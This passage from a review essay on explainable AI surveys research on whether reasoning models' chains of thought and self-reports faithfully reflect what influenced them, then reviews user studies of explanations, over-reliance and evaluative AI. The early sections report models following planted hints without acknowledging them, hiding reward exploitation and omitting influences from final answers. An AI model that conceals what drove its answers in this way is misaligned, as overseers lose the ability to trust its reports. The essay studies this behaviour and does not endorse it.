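Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but this text may not accurately record how they decided. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key, to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

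*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each of which pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before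 only 35.5% of the time.

The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the method, so a rate from one study is a poor guide to how often a model will acknowledge what influenced its answer in other settings. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for the same model and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Even on identical responses, Young's two ways of detecting an acknowledgement gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

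The most worrying result for Broad-XAI is that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the difference as suppression, though a final answer to a multiple-choice question may simply be too short to discuss influences. Either way, a user who sees only the answer doesn't learn about the hint. An explainer should therefore have access to the chain of thought, but should not treat it as complete.

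Planted hints are artificial, and they become less useful for testing as newer models stop being misled by them. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two questions that logically required opposite answers, and changed their reasoning to support it each time. Reasoning models also did this, though less often.

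### Can a model report its own internal state?

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought, but introspection would require the model to report something about its activations that it couldn't work out from that text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just output a word that the state makes likely.

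Lindsey tested this at Anthropic by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as "dust", to a model's activations and asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before the word appeared in its output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, the model may have made up details such as how the thought felt.

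Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to explaining an action. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When they also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, it answered that the word was intentional. This is encouraging because the model's answer apparently depended on its earlier state, but anyone who can alter that state can also make the model claim an intention it never had.

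Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models were detecting only that something was odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced the pattern of Lindsey's results, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer. The Claude model that Lindsey tested might do better, but the researchers had no access to it.

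A report can be accurate without depending on the value it describes. Suppose the car always reports "I was 90% sure" because its belief is typically 90% when someone checks. The report will usually be right, but it won't change if an engineer sets the belief to 60%. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found this fault, which they call causal bypass, in language models trained to report values such as the activation of one neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers replaced the value, many reports didn't change to match. Training on replaced values largely fixed this, though not for neurons absent from the training.

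The newest results don't settle how much language models can introspect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports a causal link between internal disturbances and models' reports, and argues that models process information about their state before answering. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. It answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they disturbed one layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they disturbed another.

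Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations, and it was right 99.1% of the time in the first of these settings. A probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights. The information is so easy to find that a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its own reasoning, so a model that passes this test might still be unable to report correctly why it recommended a particular route.

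### Unreliable testimony or a source that training can improve?

One reading of this evidence is that self-reports are unreliable. A model's explanation is just as fluent when it leaves out the influence of a hint as when it mentions it. Singh and colleagues point out that people also make up reasons for their own behaviour, as psychologists have long known. On this reading, a car's designers should use a language model only to put the results of other tools into words.

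Models may instead be poor at explaining themselves mostly because nobody has trained them to do it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's answers | Exactly right |
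|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |

The untrained model rarely predicted that removing the hint would change anything. Training made a large difference, and the copy of Qwen3-8B learned to explain the original Qwen3-8B much better than Llama did. Strictly speaking, the copy was not explaining itself, because training had changed its weights. Li and colleagues still recommend checking such explanations by experiment when the stakes are high.

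Other evidence suggests that self-knowledge can help. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, however, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, but good performance on one task doesn't simply carry over to another.

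The second reading seems right about what developers could build, and the first seems right about what users can rely on without a check. Self-reports can help engineers choose what to test. If a self-report from the car's language model lists the look as a possible cause, engineers can rerun the decision without it, which is much quicker than testing every possible cause. They can also use the reruns as training data to reward true explanations more than pleasing ones.

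But that training rewards accurate explanations only for the kinds of question that someone has tested. An explainer could become accurate about looks and crossings but still give answers about its safety settings that please people without being accurate. Developers should keep some kinds of question out of training and measure accuracy on those. They should also test systems that have an incentive to mislead, because Mayne and colleagues' results come from models with no obvious reason to do so.

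## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation of a self-driving car's behaviour can be accurate without helping the passenger. To find out whether it helps, researchers first have to decide what to measure. The easiest approach is to ask people whether they are satisfied, whether they understand and whether they trust the system. Their answers matter to a company that wants people to ride in its cars, but they are only opinions. People need explanations to predict what the car will do, find its faults and rely on it only when it is right.

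*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) calls for researchers to measure these abilities directly. It points out that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it serves its intended purpose. Ratings can also depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded. The table lists the measures the paper suggests for people who are trying to understand or debug an agent, with examples for the car.

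| Measure | Example for the car | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | "Will the car slow down here?" | People may guess easily, and one action reveals little about a long journey |
| Goal | "Is the car trying to save time or avoid all risk?" | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | "Is the car getting into position for its exit?" | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
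| Counterfactual | "What would have made the car slow down?" | A counterfactual explanation may give away the answer |
| Time taken | Seconds needed to answer any of these | Times vary for many unrelated reasons |

When people and agents work together, researchers can also measure the team's score or how often its members get in each other's way. However, a good score doesn't prove the explanations helped, because the team might have done as well without them.

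### Do people know when they have understood?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

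| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although the description hardly helped them. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time. They gave their lowest ratings to the expected rewards, although these produced the second-best results.

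The two explanations that looked ahead worked better than the two about the next action, as one would expect for a question about goals. But the expected rewards mostly helped people spot the agent that was trying to lose, because only that agent had negative rewards. Each person answered just four questions per explanation. Several said the instructions or explanations confused them, so clearer descriptions might have produced better results.

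An earlier study, *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), found a similar mismatch for a simulated self-driving car. In it, 231 people predicted the car's next moves in four highway scenes, before and after reading how the car made decisions. Everyone received the same decision procedure, shown as a decision tree, a paragraph, simplified text or program code. People rated the simplified text more useful than the tree, but those who saw the tree made significantly better predictions.

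One of their measures also took confidence into account:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a correct prediction and -1 for a wrong one, $c$ is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ mean after and before the explanation. Someone who replaces a wrong prediction made with confidence 0.8 with a correct one made with confidence 0.6 gains 1.4 points. Someone who repeats the wrong prediction but lowers their confidence from 0.8 to 0.2 still gains 0.6 points, for realising that they don't know.

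People's sense of understanding and their performance can also improve together. In *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people who had never worked on explainable AI tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers gave identical answers for the five images shown, so people had to judge them by their explanations. A third of them then studied an explanation alone for 15 minutes, a third discussed it with an ordinary vision-language model, and a third discussed it with a version trained for such conversations. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 47% for those who studied alone, from 46% to 54% with the ordinary model and from 46% to 67% with the trained one. Self-rated understanding also rose most with the trained model.

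This is encouraging for explanation through conversation, but the trial was small. The researchers split each group of 20 among four explanation methods, leaving five people per method in each group. They had also chosen images for which the better classifiers gave more sensible explanations. The trial therefore shows that conversation can help people read an informative explanation, but not how often explanations are informative.

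### Relying on a system only when it is right

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the hypothetical car has a safety operator, and at each of 100 junctions the car advises the operator to continue or stop. The advice is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. The table shows what the operator does with and without explanations.

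| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| With explanations | 63 | 7 | 21 | 9 |

Explanations raise over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, from 50% (15 out of 30) to 70% (21 out of 30). They lower under-reliance, the share of right advice that the operator rejects, from 20% to 10%. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision, so the operator makes 71 correct decisions without explanations and 72 with them.

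Measuring only accuracy would show a slight improvement, even though the operator now accepts six more wrong recommendations. Accepting a recommendation to continue when the car should stop could get someone hurt, whereas rejecting a correct one may delay the car by only a few seconds.

Measuring only over-reliance is a mistake, because a system can reduce it by leading people to ignore all its advice. Even so, the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance and only eight that measured under-reliance.

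People may also agree with advice because they had already reached the same conclusion. To allow for this, researchers can ask for a decision before showing the advice, then look at cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. They can then measure two rates, both of which should be high. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is how often they kept their own answer when the AI was wrong.

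*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used these measures with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. Everyone received advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, but they received different kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% |
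| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But when the AI was wrong, people with any of these explanations were significantly worse at keeping a correct answer, and those who used the language-model chatbot were significantly worse at this than those who used the dashboard. People who used that chatbot also knew less about which facts had influenced the AI than people with the other explanations did.

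He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. This fits their finding that people who reported more understanding and trust also tended to over-rely on the AI, though a correlation can't show which caused which. The result matters for Broad-XAI because it prefers to deliver explanations through conversation. A fluent conversation about a wrong decision may make people less likely to notice the error.

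### Does adding levels help?

None of these trials tested the central claim of Broad-XAI, that people benefit when an explanation covers more levels. The loan trial used only reactive explanation methods, and Towers and colleagues did not combine their methods. Anderson and colleagues came closest in their strategy-game study, but they did not report a test comparing two levels with one.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails and another 342 to tell two species of sparrow apart. One group had no help, and a second saw the AI's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts the AI had detected, such as a striped chest. A fourth could change those concepts and see whether the answer changed. The AI was right about eight of the ten items each person classified.

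| Help | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with showing the answer alone. It did help people catch the AI's mistakes about emails, where accuracy was 68% with concepts and 55% without them.

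About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When the researchers excluded them from the sparrow results, accuracy in that group rose to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. However, this comparison removes the least active people from only one group, so the groups compared are no longer the ones randomly assigned. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, which is some reassurance but doesn't fix this problem.

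Every stage in this trial explained the same prediction, so the extra information stayed at the reactive level. The results can't show whether someone who knows what the car detected would also benefit from knowing its goals. A trial of that question could work like this:

1. Have everyone predict what the car will do in several scenes, without any explanation.
2. Randomly assign people to receive no explanation, a reactive explanation, a longer reactive explanation or an explanation that covers several levels. The two long explanations should take the same time to read, so that extra reading time doesn't look like a benefit of the extra levels.
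3. Remove the explanations and test everyone on new scenes, such as a marked crossing where someone looks towards the car. Run the car's software to get the right answers.
4. Include scenes where the car is about to make a mistake, and ask whether a safety operator should override it.
5. Test everyone again a week later with more new scenes, to see whether they learned how the car works or just remembered some phrases for a few minutes.

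The number of people needed depends on the size of the expected benefit. Suppose 60% of people would predict correctly without an explanation, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If each person makes one prediction, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.60)^2} \approx 149$$

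or about 150 people. Ten predictions per person would reduce this number, but not to 15, because someone who gets one scene right is more likely to get others right too. With a correlation of 0.2 between a person's answers, each group would need about 42 people.

Comparing one level of explanation with several is harder. If a reactive explanation already raises accuracy to 70% and the other levels raise it to 75%, the same formula gives about 1,250 people per group, or about 350 if each person makes ten predictions. The researchers would also have to recruit extra people to allow for those who don't return a week later. A trial with 60 people would probably miss a benefit of this size.

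### Miller's alternative

Dazeley and colleagues drew on Tim Miller's research on human explanation. Miller has since argued, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), that most explanations justify whatever the machine recommends, and that people often accept or dismiss the recommendation without examining the reasons. He proposes helping people make decisions with evaluative AI, in which the person chooses which hypotheses to consider and the system gives evidence for and against each one. The system can rule out unlikely options but need not recommend one.

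In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the system highlights the three most likely. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then check the evidence for melanoma in the same way.

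Miller bases this on research into how people make good decisions. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures the weight of evidence that a fact $x$ gives to a hypothesis $h$:

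$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ means that the hypothesis is false. A positive value supports the hypothesis and a negative value counts against it. In the car example, a look is three times as common among people who give way, so it has a weight of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, in favour of giving way. The absence of a look has a weight of $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about -0.7.

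One study tested whether explanations help people by asking 302 participants to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence without the answer | 54.2% | 41.3% |
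| Evidence about all three prices, without the answer | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw the evidence about all three prices also gave significantly better probability estimates than either other group, and took no longer. They agreed with the model's mistakes much less often than people who saw its answer, but rejected a few more correct answers.

Hiding the AI's answer doesn't help when the evidence people see is misleading. For one expensive house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. In a follow-up experiment, everyone who saw this evidence wrongly chose medium.

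Other trials have been less favourable. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had 375 people estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The average squared error was 0.230 for people who could open evidence for and against, 0.200 for people without help, and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person is very few. But only 63% of those who could open the evidence did so for every stranger, which supports Miller's own worry that people might ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations.

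He and colleagues also tried an "evaluative" chatbot that steered people towards the facts they had used in their first decision. It did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chatbot. However, people still saw the AI's recommendation, so the experiment tested only part of Miller's idea.

The most recent trial looked at how much evidence people need before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. If $H$ is the share of real themes that a person accepts and $F$ is the share of false ones, then

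$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[Z(H) + Z(F)\bigr]$$

where $Z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The value of $d'$ measures how well the person can tell real themes from false ones, and $c$ measures how reluctant they are to say yes. For example, someone who accepts 70% of real themes and 10% of false ones has almost the same $d'$ as someone who accepts 79% and 16%. If half the themes are real, their accuracy is also similar, at 80% and about 82%, but the second person makes far more false accusations if the task is to identify criminal suspects.

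Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between Benk and Miller's groups. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people without AI in this respect, and they were the slowest, taking 49 seconds per decision compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation.

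Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. That seems too strong as a general description, because people were very reluctant to say yes to begin with, and a lower threshold could have partly corrected this. But it would be a serious problem if a safety operator started to need less evidence that it was safe to continue.

These trials give decent evidence that recommendations change how people judge, and weaker evidence that evaluative AI leads to better decisions. Supporters of Broad-XAI can also reply that much of Miller's criticism doesn't apply to their main task. When the passenger asks why the car didn't give way, for example, the car has already acted, so there is no recommendation to accept or reject. Miller accepts that explanations have uses beyond decision support, such as regulation and scientific discovery, and describes evaluative AI as a form of explainable AI.

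The levels could supply the evidence that Miller wants. If the person with the bicycle thinks the car failed to detect them, the detection score of 0.70 counts against that hypothesis. If they think the car was trying to save time, the fact that it would have slowed down if its safety weight had been 2 supports them. Checking the four candidate explanations of the Tempe crash against the NTSB's record worked in much the same way.

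This reply is less convincing for a safety operator, who must decide whether to override the car before it acts. The loan trial gives designers a reason to show the operator evidence for and against continuing before any recommendation. Researchers could add another group to the proposed trial to test whether this works better than explaining a recommendation at several levels.
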